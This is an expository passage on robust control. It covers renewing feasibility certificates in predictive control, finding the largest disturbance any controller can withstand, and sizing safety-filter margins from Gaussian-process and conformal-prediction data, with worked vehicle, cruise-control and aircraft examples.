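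Shortening the interval between updates may also help little by itself. Halving the interval roughly halves the error added per step, but feedback of the same strength in real time then corrects only about half as much per step. For the slowest contraction factor in the study, 0.9418 per update, w/(1 − L) falls by only about 1.5%. Most of the benefit would have to come from other changes, such as stronger feedback or a smaller allowance for motion between updates.

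### Renewing the certificate

Most machines run for much longer than their planning horizon. A predictive controller replans after every step, so it needs a new certificate at every update. Having a certificate at one update does not by itself guarantee that one will exist at the next.

The obvious candidate for a new plan is the unused part of the old one. Suppose a measurement shows that the first step went wrong by w. Without corrective feedback, this deviation can grow to Lʲw after j more steps. The old plan reserved a margin for j + 1 steps at that moment, and the new plan needs a margin for only j steps. The difference between the two is

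w(Lʲ⁺¹ − 1)/(L − 1) − w(Lʲ − 1)/(L − 1) = Lʲw,

exactly the room that the deviation needs. With L = 1.2 and w = 1 cm, the margins for two and three steps are 2.2 cm and 3.64 cm. An initial deviation of 1 cm grows to 1.44 cm in two steps, which is the difference between them. Polver and colleagues build this into their assumptions by requiring each margin to cover the previous one plus the effect of one new disturbance. The growing margin is therefore what pays for the renewal.

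But the old plan is one step too short, so the controller must add a step at the end. This is always possible if the plan ends in a robust control invariant set, a set of states in which some control policy can keep the system forever under any allowed disturbance. In the tube design for chaotic systems, the real deviation never leaves the tube, and the planned path ends in a set where a simple feedback rule can keep it. One feasible plan at the start therefore guarantees a feasible plan at every later update. In the simulation, the optimisation never failed in 20,000 updates.

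This guarantee depends on the sets being exactly invariant, but a numerical method may find only a set that is invariant up to a small tolerance. Suppose the safe half-width is 1 and the tolerance is 0.02, so that a system within a distance d of its path is guaranteed only to be within d + 0.02 of it at the next renewal. If the system starts on the path, the bound on its distance is 0.02 after one renewal, 0.2 after ten and 1 after fifty. The bound then equals the safe half-width, so the certificate can't cover another renewal.

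Fifty renewals are not many. A controller that updates ten times a second uses them up in 5 seconds, and one with the 5-millisecond interval of the chaotic-systems study in a quarter of a second. To last for 20,000 updates, the loss per renewal must be no more than 0.00005. The real system may well stay safe for longer, because its errors won't all point in the same direction, but a worst-case certificate can't count on that. (Certificates that hold only with some probability face a further problem, since the chances of failure accumulate as well.)

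The loss of 0.02 acts here as w does in the error recursion with L = 1. If the dynamics also multiply the distance by 1.2 between renewals, the margin lasts for only 13 renewals. If feedback multiplies it by 0.9, the guaranteed distance levels off at 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 and the renewals can continue indefinitely. Any factor up to 0.98 keeps the distance within 1. A designer who can't compute an exactly invariant set should therefore look for a set that contracts slightly, by more than the numerical tolerance.

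### What a fresh measurement resets

An exact measurement resets the prediction error to zero, so the controller can then plan up to 16 steps ahead again. The 16-step limit therefore applies to each plan separately, not to the whole life of the machine.

Measuring the vehicle's position does not change it, though. If errors have pushed the vehicle 0.98 m from the centre line, an exact reading confirms that it is 2 cm from the wall. The fifty-renewal limit holds even with perfect measurements, because the errors have physically moved the system toward the wall and only control can move it back. Measuring the state does not reduce w either, so the next plan is subject to the same one-step error unless the engineer uses the data to improve the model or its error bound.

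Real measurements are also inexact. *SJEPA* (2026) includes a starting error e(0) in the bound, which becomes

e(k) ≤ Lᵏ·e(0) + w(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1).

Suppose the sensor can be wrong by 5 cm. With L = 1.2 and w = 1 cm, the longest certifiable horizon in the corridor falls from 16 steps to 12. A perfect model, with w = 0, would still give only 16 steps, because the measurement error alone would then fill the available space. To certify a longer horizon, the engineer needs a better sensor or stronger feedback.

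Many sensors measure only part of the state, so the controller has to estimate the rest from earlier readings and the model. In *Robust Output Feedback MPC with Reduced Conservatism under Ellipsoidal Uncertainty*, Ji, Geng and Driggs-Campbell (2022) study a system with two state variables in which the sensor reads only their sum, with some noise. The bound on the estimation error settles at a fixed size greater than zero, and each new reading resets the error only to that level.

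This remaining error can be enough to rule out every action. Ji and colleagues limit the control input to values between −3 and 3, allow disturbances of up to 0.25 in both the state and the measurement, and compare three ways of calculating the long-run margin on the input. Two earlier methods enclose the round error sets in boxes and give margins of 3.884 and 3.447. Both margins exceed the limit of 3, so neither method leaves a certifiable input. The method Ji and colleagues propose works with the round sets directly and gives a margin of 1.963, so the plan can use inputs between about −1.04 and 1.04.

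## The largest disturbance that any controller can withstand

The vehicle's feedback rule and the three margin calculations that Ji and colleagues compared each had its own limit. A better rule or a tighter calculation can raise such a limit, but if a machine has limited motors and a bounded safe set, no controller can withstand a large enough disturbance.

To find that size, we need to know whether the safe set contains a robust control invariant set. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (Saoud and Arcak, 2023) gives a one-step test for a candidate set. From every state in the set, some allowed input must keep the next state in the set, whatever the disturbance. Checking one step is enough because the next state is also in the set, where the same test applies. If no set inside the safe set passes, every controller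 can fail from every starting state.

The union of two sets that pass also passes, so there is a largest one, which contains all the others. A set that passes still passes if the disturbance is smaller or the motors are stronger. So as the disturbance grows, the largest set can only shrink or stay the same, until it disappears at a single critical disturbance size. For linear systems with no control left to choose, Schulze Darup, Schaich and Cannon (2016) characterise this critical size and give an efficient algorithm for computing it.

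### Working backwards from the safe set

The standard way to find the largest invariant set is to start with the whole safe set and repeatedly discard states from which no controller can guarantee safety. Let C₀ be the safe set and Cₖ the set of states from which a controller can guarantee k more safe steps. Each round of the calculation computes Cₖ₊₁ from Cₖ.

1. Shrink Cₖ by the disturbance. What remains are the predictions that end up in Cₖ whatever the disturbance does.
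2. Enlarge the result by every correction the motors can make.
3. Find the states that the uncontrolled dynamics would carry into this enlarged set.
4. Keep only those that also lie in the safe set.

For a linear system x′ = Ax + Bu + w, with safe set X, inputs in U and disturbances in W, Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, write the round as

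Cₖ₊₁ = A⁻¹[(Cₖ ⊖ W) ⊕ (−BU)] ∩ X.

Here ⊕ adds every element of one set to every element of the other, and A⁻¹ gives the states that A maps into the set in brackets.

If Cₖ is empty for some k, all later sets are empty too, because a controller that cannot guarantee k safe steps from a state cannot guarantee k + 1. An engineer can therefore stop at the first empty set and conclude that no controller can guarantee safety indefinitely. A non-empty Cₖ shows only that a controller can guarantee k safe steps from some states.

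### A vehicle with limited steering

Suppose the vehicle is again on a floor that is highest along the centre line, this time in a hall 10 m wide. Its distance x from the centre line, positive to the right, follows

x′ = 1.2x + u + e.

The steering u can move the vehicle by up to 0.6 m per step in either direction, and the error e can be up to w metres in either direction. The vehicle must stay within 5 m of the centre line.

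If Cₖ extends c metres to each side, removing the error leaves c − w, adding the steering gives c − w + 0.6, and going back one step divides this by 1.2. The next half-width is therefore

(c − w + 0.6)/1.2,

or 5 if that is smaller. If c is less than w, nothing remains after the first operation and the next set is empty.

For w = 0.4, the half-widths are 5, 4.33, 3.78, 3.31 and so on, approaching 1 m. The set with half-width 1 m is invariant. From its edge, the floor would carry the vehicle to 1.2 m, full steering brings the predicted position back to 0.6 m, and the error puts the real position between 0.2 m and 1.0 m, still inside the set. Every set in the sequence is wider than this and none is invariant, so a programmer who stops early and uses the last one has no valid certificate.

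In general, the half-width settles where c = (c − w + 0.6)/1.2, which gives c = 3 − 5w.

| Largest error w | Half-width of the largest invariant set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 m |
| 0.25 m | 1.75 m |
| 0.4 m | 1 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Anything above 0.5 m | No set |

Even a perfect model certifies only 3 m of the available 5 m. Beyond 3 m, the slope moves the vehicle outwards by more than 0.6 m per step, which is more than the steering can undo.

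### Why the set vanishes at once

At w = 0.5 the vehicle still has a strip 1 m wide in which it can stay forever, but at w = 0.51 it has no such strip. The formula 3 − 5w seems to predict that the strip would instead shrink gradually to a point at w = 0.6, where the error is as strong as the steering.

The formula stops applying at w = 0.5 because the controller has to steer before the error is known. The real position can be up to w to either side of the controller's target, so an invariant set must have a half-width of at least w. The half-width 3 − 5w shrinks as w grows and reaches that minimum at w = 0.5.

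The limit also follows from a single correction. A vehicle that aims for the centre line can end up w away from it. By the next step the floor stretches this deviation to 1.2w, and the steering can cancel it only if 1.2w ≤ 0.6, which means w ≤ 0.5. If w is larger, some deviation can remain after each correction, and disturbances that keep pushing the same way make it grow until the vehicle leaves the safe set.

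If the controller could see each error before choosing the steering, the limit would be 0.6 and the set would shrink to a point without a jump. (The definition of Cₖ that Trodden and colleagues print lets the inputs depend on the disturbances in this way, but their recursion and their stated assumptions make the controller choose first.)

An older approach fixes the set and finds the largest disturbance it can withstand. De Santis (1994), in *On positively invariant sets for discrete-time linear systems with disturbance*, used one step of a backward recursion to study these maximal disturbance sets. For the vehicle, a strip of half-width s must be wide enough to hold the error, so w ≤ s, and the steering must be able to hold the vehicle at the strip's edge, so w ≤ 0.6 − 0.2s.

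| Half-width s of the strip | Largest error it can take | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0.25 m | Width of the strip |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m | Both |
| 1 m | 0.4 m | Steering |
| 1.75 m | 0.25 m | Steering |
| 3 m | 0 | Steering |

No strip can withstand a disturbance larger than 0.5 m. De Santis (1997), in *On Invariant-Sets for Constrained Discrete-Time Linear-Systems with Disturbances and Parametric Uncertainties*, gave explicit expressions for the largest sets of disturbances, errors in the model's coefficients, or both, that a system can tolerate when its control and state are limited.

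Just above the limit, the recursion needs many steps to show that no safe controller exists. With w = 0.51, the set C₂₄ extends 0.507 m to each side, and C₂₅ is the first empty set. A controller that plans 20 steps ahead could therefore find a certificate from anywhere within about 0.57 m of the centre line, even though no controller can keep the vehicle safe for 25 steps against the worst errors. With w = 1, the sixth set is already empty.

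### Limits for systems with many variables

Each round of the recursion adds, subtracts and intersects sets, which becomes expensive when the system has many variables. Trodden and colleagues derive formulas that can rule out every controller without running it. The controller may use any function of the current state and may change it at every step. The formulas assume that the system is linear with known coefficients and that the controller measures the state exactly. (Nonlinear systems with unknown dynamics have limits of their own.)

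The derivation finds one-variable systems like the vehicle inside the larger one. Take a left eigenvector φ of the matrix A, a list of weights for which φ·(Ax) = λ(φ·x) for every x. The weighted sum ξ = φ·x then follows

ξ′ = λξ + (push from the control) + (push from the disturbance).

The eigenvalue λ of A corresponds to 1.2 in the vehicle example. If no controller can keep ξ within the range that the safe set allows, no controller can keep the whole state in the safe set.

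Trodden and colleagues describe the disturbance set as α times a fixed shape and look for values of α that are too large. Write h(X) for the largest ξ in the safe set, h(U) for the largest push the control can give ξ, and h(W) for the largest push from the fixed shape. These are values of the support function, which also gave the margins for safe sets with straight sides. If all the sets are symmetric about zero and λ is positive, no controller exists when

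α > h(U) / (λ·h(W)), for λ of 1 or more,

α > [(1 − λ)·h(X) + h(U)] / h(W), for λ below 1.

Both formulas assume that λ·h(X) exceeds h(U), which means the control cannot bring ξ from the edge of its range to zero in one step. If it can do so, the bound is h(X)/h(W), the size at which the disturbance alone is as wide as the safe range.

For the vehicle, which has one variable, the formulas give the exact limit.

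| λ | Largest error, hall 10 m wide | Largest error, hall 20 m wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 m | 2.6 m |
| 0.9 | 1.1 m | 1.6 m |
| 1 | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
| 1.2 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 1.5 | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |

The jump is even larger when λ is below 1. With λ = 0.8 in the narrower hall, the whole safe set is invariant for errors up to 1.6 m, and no part of it is invariant for any larger error.

A negative eigenvalue λ makes ξ change sign at every step, but if the sets are symmetric, the same formulas apply with |λ| in place of λ. With complex eigenvalues, the test direction must rotate with the state, so the calculation has to check several directions. The distinction between stable and unstable systems remains.

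### Why a wider safe region does not help an unstable system

The width of the hall makes no difference in the table once λ reaches 1. To see why, suppose the errors always push the vehicle outwards. After the first steering command, k errors act on it, but only k − 1 further commands can respond, because each error comes after the command for its step. Each push also grows by a factor of λ at every later step. With r for the distance from the centre line to a wall, a controller can guarantee k safe steps only if

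w(1 + λ + … + λᵏ⁻¹) ≤ r + 0.6(1 + λ + … + λᵏ⁻²).

For λ = 1.2, this gives the following limits on w.

| Steps k | r = 5 m | r = 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.10 m | 7.15 m |
| 10 | 0.67 m | 2.41 m |
| 20 | 0.52 m | 0.77 m |
| 40 | 0.50 m | 0.51 m |

The distance r enters only once, while both sums grow by about a fifth with every step, so r eventually stops mattering and only the ratio of the sums remains, which approaches 1/λ. If λ is below 1, the sums level off, and r still matters however many steps we count.

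A wider hall therefore only delays the first empty set. With w = 0.51, making the hall ten times as wide moves the first empty set from C₂₅ to C₃₈. Nearly all the added space is useless from the start, because the vehicle cannot return from beyond 3 m even without errors.

Stronger steering raises the limit in direct proportion. Correcting more often also helps a little. Updating twice as often lowers the growth between updates from a factor of 1.2 to about 1.1. If the error comes from a force that acts throughout the step, as wind does, the steering can then withstand a force that would move the vehicle about 0.55 m in one original step, up from 0.5 m. Even faster updates can bring this close to 0.6 m, where the force is as strong as the steering, but no further.

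### How close the formulas come to the true limit

Trodden and colleagues test their bounds on two systems with two variables each. They find the exact limits by running the backward recursion for many values of α until it produces an empty set.

Their first system has eigenvalues of 1.2 and −1.5, so it is unstable in two directions. The state must satisfy |x₁| ≤ 5 and |x₂| ≤ 2, the input lies between −0.5 and 1, and the disturbance can change each variable by up to α per step. Because the input can push harder one way than the other, the formula has to be worked out for both directions, and the larger result counts. For the eigenvalue 1.2, the control's push is 0.221 in one direction and 0.441 in the other, and the disturbance's push is 1.285. The bound is

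0.441/(1.2 × 1.285) ≈ 0.286.

The eigenvalue −1.5 gives about 0.53. Either one is enough to rule out a controller, so none exists for α above 0.286.

The bound of 0.286 is too high, at least partly because the input range is lopsided. A constant input at the middle of the range only shifts the point around which the system balances, so the correction available in each direction is half the total range. That is (0.221 + 0.441)/2 = 0.331, and dividing by 1.2 × 1.285 gives about 0.215. No controller can withstand a disturbance larger than that, so 0.286 is at least a third too high.

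The other system is a double integrator, the standard model of a cart whose motor changes its speed. Position and speed must both stay between −5 and 5. The motor's push is at most 1, and the disturbance is a push of up to α that acts at the same point as the motor. The only eigenvalue is 1, and its eigenvector gives a bound of α = 1, where the disturbance is as strong as the motor.

That eigenvector includes the speed but not the position. Trodden and colleagues derive a further bound from a direction that includes the position. They report that this bound is at first the weaker of the two, then tight over a range of horizons, and that the exact limit is slightly below it.

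A short calculation confirms that the limit is below 1. A steady push of α moves the cart by α × 11²/2 = 60.5α in eleven steps. The motor can respond only from the second step on, so it can undo at most 10²/2 = 50 of this. The cart therefore leaves its range if 60.5α − 50 > 5, which happens for α above about 0.91. If the position limit were 50 instead of 5, the same reasoning over 101 steps would give 0.99. A wider range therefore raises this estimate, even though the range does not appear in the eigenvector formula.

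Trodden and colleagues conclude that their bounds are sometimes tight and sometimes conservative. A bound that is too high never rules out a controllable system, but it can leave an engineer searching for a controller that does not exist. For disturbances below the bound, the formulas don't show whether a controller exists. Trodden and colleagues leave the question of how small a disturbance must be for a controller to exist to future work. For a particular machine, an engineer can show that a controller exists by finding one that works.

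### When the actuator runs out first

The usual candidate is a controller that follows a planned path and uses feedback to keep the real state in a tube around it. Feedback needs part of the motor's input range U, and the plan may use only the rest. If the feedback rule multiplies the deviation by K and the deviations fill a set Z, the plan's inputs must lie in U ⊖ KZ. Control engineers call this input tightening. The certificate then depends on two sets that can become empty, the tightened set of inputs and the tightened set of states.

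In the vehicle example, the rule steers back by K times the deviation, so each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − K. The table shows the long-run margins and the largest w that each allows in the 10 m hall.

| K | Tube half-width | Steering held back | Limit from position | Limit from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10w | 3w | 0.5 m | 0.2 m |
| 0.4 | 5w | 2w | 1 m | 0.3 m |
| 0.7 | 2w | 1.4w | 2.5 m | 0.43 m |
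| 1.2 | w | 1.2w | 5 m | 0.5 m |
| 1.6 | 1.67w | 2.67w | 3 m | 0.225 m |

The position column depends only on whether the long-run deviations fit inside the safe set. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, prove that a test of this kind is exact for stable linear systems with no control left to choose, even if their coefficients are uncertain too. But steering is also limited, and in every row that limit is reached before the position limit.

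With K = 0.4 and w = 0.35, the tightened set of positions still extends 3.25 m to each side, so a check of positions alone would show plenty of room. But the feedback may need 0.7 m of steering and the vehicle has only 0.6 m, so a tube with this rule has no certifiable action.

The plan is also restricted before that point. With w = 0.25, the feedback reserves 0.5 m of steering and leaves 0.1 m for the plan. That is enough to hold a planned position against the slope only up to 0.5 m from the centre line, although the tightened set of positions extends to 3.75 m.

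Strengthening the feedback from K = 0.3 to K = 1.2 narrows the tube so much that the total steering held back falls. Above 1.2 the vehicle overshoots, and both margins grow again. At K = 1.2 the rule reaches 0.5 m, which is the limit for any controller in this example.

### Cancelling the disturbance

A controller can also estimate part of the disturbance and cancel it. *Robust Adaptive MPC in the Presence of Nonlinear Time-Varying Uncertainties* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits the disturbance into a matched part, which acts through the same channels as the control, and an unmatched part, which does not. An adaptive controller estimates the matched part and applies the opposite input. A feedback rule reduces the effect of the unmatched part on the variables that matter most, and a predictive controller plans within tightened limits on states and inputs.

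The safety theorem assumes that both tightened sets are non-empty. Tao and colleagues explain that if the whole disturbance is matched, a short enough sampling time and a fast enough filter make the state margin as small as desired, so some usable states always remain. The input margin instead approaches the size of the disturbance, because cancelling a disturbance takes an equal input. The motors must therefore be strong enough to cancel the disturbance completely, which is the same requirement as the 0.6 m ceiling for a vehicle with very fast updates.

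With an unmatched disturbance, the safe set must also have room for the deviations that remain after cancellation, and the motors must have enough range left for the feedback that responds to them. Some tube methods choose the feedback rule and the tube in a single optimisation that guarantees non-empty sets. Tao and colleagues could not include this guarantee in theirs, because the error left after cancellation depends on the feedback rule they are trying to choose. The engineer has to design the rule first and then check that the sets are non-empty.

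Their simulation of an F-16 fighter shows how unevenly the margins can fall. The angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, must stay within 4 degrees. Its tightened limit is 3.89 degrees, a loss of about 3%. The elevator, the control surface that pitches the aircraft, can move 25 degrees either way, but the plan may use only 15.07 degrees, a loss of about 40%. According to their formula, roughly 4.3 degrees of the reserve go to cancelling the matched disturbance and 5.6 to feedback. (They also print a total reserve of 7.40 degrees, which fits neither the formula nor the range they give the planner.)

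The small loss in angle of attack is deliberate. Tao and colleagues compared several feedback rules and found that those with a smaller margin on the angle of attack needed more of the control range. An engineer who looked only at the safety-critical angle of attack would think the aircraft was far from its feasibility limit, even though the elevator had already lost two fifths of its range.

The fast sampling is also demanding. For the F-16, Tao and colleagues derived the margins with a sampling time of 10⁻⁷ seconds, or ten million estimates per second. They then ran the simulation at 10⁻⁴ seconds. The certificate does not cover this slower controller, because the longer sampling time violates a condition of their proof. The aircraft still stayed within the calculated bounds, so the margins may well be larger than necessary.

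## Margins estimated from data

The limits so far assume a known bound on the model error, but engineers often have to estimate this bound from measurements. The margin then depends on the amount of data and the required confidence, as well as on the quality of the model. With too little data, there may be no certifiable action even if the model is nearly exact.

### One inequality for the present action

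A safety filter replaces an unsafe command with the closest action that meets a safety condition. Many filters derive this condition from a barrier function, a function B of the state that is zero or positive exactly in the safe set. The condition is

rate of change of B ≥ −γ(B),

where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. B may fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly near the boundary of the safe set and not at all on it, so the state never leaves the set.

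In the corridor, B could be the distance to the right wall. If γ(B) is B per second, the vehicle may approach the wall at up to 0.5 m/s from 0.5 m away, at up to 0.1 m/s from 0.1 m away, and not at all once it touches it. The filter checks only this inequality for the present action, so it needs no planned path.

The first step is to find a suitable B, for which some available action meets the inequality at every safe state. Even with an exact model, there may be no such action at some states, because safety conditions and actuator limits can conflict. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives linear programs that certify a whole region as free of such conflicts, and conditions for recognising conflicts that no tuning of the filter can remove.

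A wrong model adds a further problem, for example in adaptive cruise control. Suppose a car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind another that drives at a steady 14 m/s. If z is the gap and v is the following car's speed, then B = z − 1.8v. At 24 m/s and a gap of 43.2 m, B is zero and the gap is closing at 10 m/s. To keep B from falling, the car must decelerate by at least 10/1.8, or about 5.6 m/s².

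For a car of 1,650 kg, this takes about 8,900 N of braking force. If the car's mass is really 3,300 kg and its rolling resistance is twice the assumed value, it takes about 17,800 N. A filter with the wrong model would allow 8,900 N, the car would slow by only 2.9 m/s every second, and the gap would become too short.

### Subtracting β standard deviations

Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, correct such errors with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown quantity together with a standard deviation. Here the unknown quantity is the model's error in the rate of change of B. From measurements of how B really changed, the Gaussian process predicts this error for any state and action, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The standard deviation is small near the data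 and grows away from it. The filter adds μ to the modelled rate and subtracts βσ as a margin:

modelled rate of change of B + μ − βσ + γ(B) ≥ 0.

The factor β is the number of standard deviations that the margin has to cover. It must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error stays within βσ of μ at all states and actions at once. Castañeda and colleagues use the formula

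β = √(2η² + 300κ ln³((N + 1)/δ)).

N is the number of data points and κ is the most information that N + 1 measurements could provide. The number η is an upper limit on the size of the error function, in a norm that is larger for functions that vary more. Higher confidence requires a smaller δ, which raises β.

Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, use a much tighter bound. For measurement noise of size s and a system with d state variables, it is essentially

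β = η + s√(2(κ + 1 + ln(d/δ))).

The next table compares the formulas for 189 data points and two state variables, with κ = 10 and η = s = 1. The values of κ, η and s are only illustrative, because they differ from system to system.

| Demanded confidence | β, 2021 formula | β, 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,296 | 6.4 |
| 99% | 1,694 | 6.7 |
| 99.9% | 2,321 | 7.1 |

For the same standard deviation, the older formula gives a margin about 200 times as large. The choice of theorem behind β could therefore be enough to leave a filter with no certifiable actions, even with the same car and data. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% increases β by 79% in the older formula and by 11% in the newer one.

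Both formulas require a value for η, which engineers cannot measure directly. As with any error bound, a value that is too small invalidates the certificate.

### How uncertain the control may be

A stronger action usually moves the system further from danger, but it also increases σ if its effect is uncertain. Whether any action is certifiable depends on which grows faster, the distance from danger or σ.

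Let a be the predicted value of (rate of change of B) + γ(B) without any control, and let b be the predicted amount that each unit of control adds to it. Their standard deviations are s_a and s_b. If the errors in a and b are uncorrelated, an action u is certifiable when

a + bu ≥ β√(s_a² + s_b²u²).

Take a = −2, b = 1, s_a = 0.5 and s_b = 0.2. Without control, the system falls short of the condition by 2, so an exact model would require u = 2. The margin raises the required u.

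| β | Smallest certifiable action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 11.1 |
| 4.5 | 21.3 |
| 5 or more | None |

At β = 5, when an action is already strong, each further unit of control raises predicted safety by 1 but also raises the margin by nearly 1. Making the action stronger therefore never removes the initial shortfall.

The sufficient condition that Castañeda and colleagues prove expresses this in general. For a single control it is

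|b| > βs_b,

so the predicted effect of the control must exceed the margin for its uncertainty. With several controls, this must hold in at least one direction. The formal test is that the matrix β²C_u − bᵀb has a negative eigenvalue, where b is now a row of effects and C_u is the covariance matrix of their errors. A strong enough action in the direction of that eigenvalue's eigenvector then meets the safety condition.

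The theorem places no limit on how strong the control can be. If the motor in the example can supply at most 10 units, the largest β for which an action is certifiable falls from 5 to about 3.9.

Castañeda and colleagues also give a condition without which no action is certifiable:

(a, b) C⁻¹ (a, b)ᵀ ≥ β²,

where C is the covariance matrix of the errors in a and b together. With uncorrelated errors and one control, it becomes a²/s_a² + b²/s_b² ≥ β². The predictions must in other words be at least β standard deviations away from zero, counting both together. In the example the left-hand side is 16 + 25 = 41, so the condition holds up to β = 6.4, although no action is certifiable from β = 5 on. Passing this test therefore doesn't show that an action exists.

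The full theorem also covers the case where the margin for the control's uncertainty exceeds its predicted effect. An action can still be certifiable in this case, but if the errors are uncorrelated, a must be positive or zero, which means the system is already heading for safety by itself. The filter therefore has no certifiable action when the system needs correction.

These conditions also show how accurately the engineer must know the control's effect for a given β. With b = 1 and β = 6.4, the standard deviation s_b must be below 0.16. With the older formula's β of 1,296, it must be below 0.0008, which is less than a tenth of a percent of the effect.

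### Learning the mass of a car

Castañeda and colleagues tested their filter in a simulation of the cruise-control problem. The filter's model used a car mass of 1,650 kg, but the true mass was 3,300 kg. The driver's desired speed was 24 m/s. Without learning, the car violated the safe distance after about 7 seconds.

The data from that failed run trained the first Gaussian process. In each later run, the car drove with the new filter until no action was certifiable. The data from that run were added to the earlier data before the next one began. After seven runs and 189 data points, the filter had a certifiable action throughout. The car then behaved almost as it would have with a filter that used the true mass.

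With the required confidence set at 95%, the filter always ran out of certifiable actions before the car violated the safe distance. A sound margin should achieve this, but the simulation could stop at that point, while a car on a road would still have needed a command. The first data set also came from a run that had already broken the safety rule.

The force on the car changes B directly here because B includes the speed. If B were only a distance, force would affect it through the acceleration. *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (Aali and Liu, 2024) extends the filter and its feasibility conditions to such cases by applying the barrier condition once for each derivative. With two stages, where γ multiplies its argument by k₁ in one and k₂ in the other, the model's error in the first derivative is multiplied by k₁ + k₂ in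 the final condition. If both factors are 5, an error of 0.1 in that derivative reduces the slack in that condition by 1. Smaller factors reduce this effect, but they also make the machine slow down further from the boundary.

### Keeping some slack

A barrier function B that is valid for an exact model can be useless if the model has any error. Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning*, point to states where the control has no effect on B and the barrier condition holds with equality. The condition is then 0 + 0·u ≥ 0, which is true for every action. Subtracting a margin of just 0.001 gives −0.001 + 0·u ≥ 0, which is false for every action, so the feasibility limit at such a state is zero.

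Lederer and colleagues therefore require a barrier function that leaves a set amount of slack wherever the control has little effect. They consider this requirement mild because, if B changes clearly with the state near the boundary of the safe set, the designer can create the slack by choosing a steep enough γ.

Elsewhere, they require the predicted effect of the control to be larger than the bound on its error, which for a single control is the same idea as |b| > βs_b. Their method monitors the ratio of the effect to the bound while the machine runs, and collects a new data point whenever the ratio falls to a threshold slightly above 1 (1.2 in their simulation).

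A measurement taken while the car is coasting would not help, because it contains no information about what the brakes or the engine do. So when the ratio reaches the threshold, the controller strengthens a weak input to a calculated minimum, always in the safe direction. In cruise control, that means braking harder than the filter alone would. In the simulation, one such measurement raises the ratio to at least 1.7, and the car returns to normal driving until the ratio falls to 1.2 again.

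This version of the cruise-control problem is a little harder because the effect of the wheel force varies with speed. The method kept the car safe with 116 data points and stopped collecting data after about 13 seconds, when the car had almost settled behind the car ahead. A comparison controller that updated its model at regular intervals, without the stronger inputs, ran out of certifiable actions after about 6 seconds and then violated the safe distance.

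Lederer and colleagues show that the input strength their proof requires grows without bound as the threshold approaches 1, so the threshold cannot be too close to 1 if the motor has limits. In the table above, the smallest certifiable action similarly rises from 11.1 to 21.3 as β goes from 4 to 4.5.

Every new data point also changes the Gaussian process and requires a new error bound, which can fail with probability δ. After N updates, the guaranteed probability of safety is 1 − Nδ, or zero if that is negative. The simulation used δ = 0.01 and 116 updates, so the guaranteed probability for the whole drive is zero and the certificate is vacuous, although each interval between updates has a 99% guarantee.

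Lowering δ to about 0.0004 would fix this by giving a 95% guarantee over 116 updates. The error bound that Lederer and colleagues use contains δ only inside a logarithm, so with the other settings of their simulation, this change would widen the margin by less than 5%.

Capone and colleagues rely on slack as well, but their filter starts without any model of the car. They assume that the real system always has an action that meets the barrier condition with some slack ε, and the filter requires only ε/2. If the margin is M, the prediction for that action can be too low by M, and the filter then subtracts M again, so the calculated slack can be 2M below the true slack. The action is still certifiable if 2M is at most ε/2, so the filter can fail only if the margin exceeds a quarter of the slack.

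At first the margin is much larger than that. When no action passes, the controller tries the one that could plausibly increase B the fastest, measures what happens and updates the model. In a 100-second simulation of the cruise-control problem, the filter often had no certifiable action at the beginning. After about 6 seconds it had enough data that it needed no further trials, and B stayed above zero throughout.

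The proof requires the controller to gather this data before the car uses up the slack. If the controller needs at most N measurements, and the barrier condition can worsen by at most R per second, the time between measurements must be shorter than ε/(RN). The theorem has this inequality the other way round, but Capone and colleagues explain that safety requires measuring often. In the simulation, the controller took up to 100,000 measurements per second, which would be demanding for a real car.

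### Margins from calibration runs

All these filters depend on assumptions about the unknown function, such as a correct η. Conformal prediction does not need these assumptions. It tests any predictor on runs that were not used to train it and uses the errors to set the margin.

A check of this kind is necessary because a learned model's confidence can be wrong. According to *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026), a region that contains 90% of the model's predicted probability may not contain 90% of real outcomes.

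Suppose an engineer makes n calibration runs with the corridor vehicle and records the prediction error in each. If the next run takes place under the same conditions, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that, if there are no ties, the new error is therefore no larger than the k-th smallest recorded error with probability k/(n + 1). For a tolerated risk δ, the engineer sets the margin to the k-th smallest recorded error, where k is the smallest whole number that is at least (n + 1)(1 − δ).

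With 99 runs and δ = 0.05, k is 95, so the margin is the fifth-largest error. With 19 runs, k is 19, and the margin is the largest error. With 18 runs, k is still 19, but there are only 18 errors, so the method returns an infinite region. No action is certifiable, even if all 18 errors were below 1 cm.

A finite region requires k to be at most n, which means

(n + 1)(1 − δ) ≤ n, or n ≥ 1/δ − 1.

A new error exceeds all n recorded ones with probability 1/(n + 1). If this probability is greater than δ, even the largest recorded error is too small a margin.

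### Risk over many steps

A plan needs margins at every step. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, divide the tolerated risk equally, so each of T steps gets δ/T. The chance that at least one region fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is δ. Replacing δ with δ/T in the formula above gives

n ≥ T/δ − 1.

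For a risk of 5% over 20 steps, the engineer needs 399 runs.

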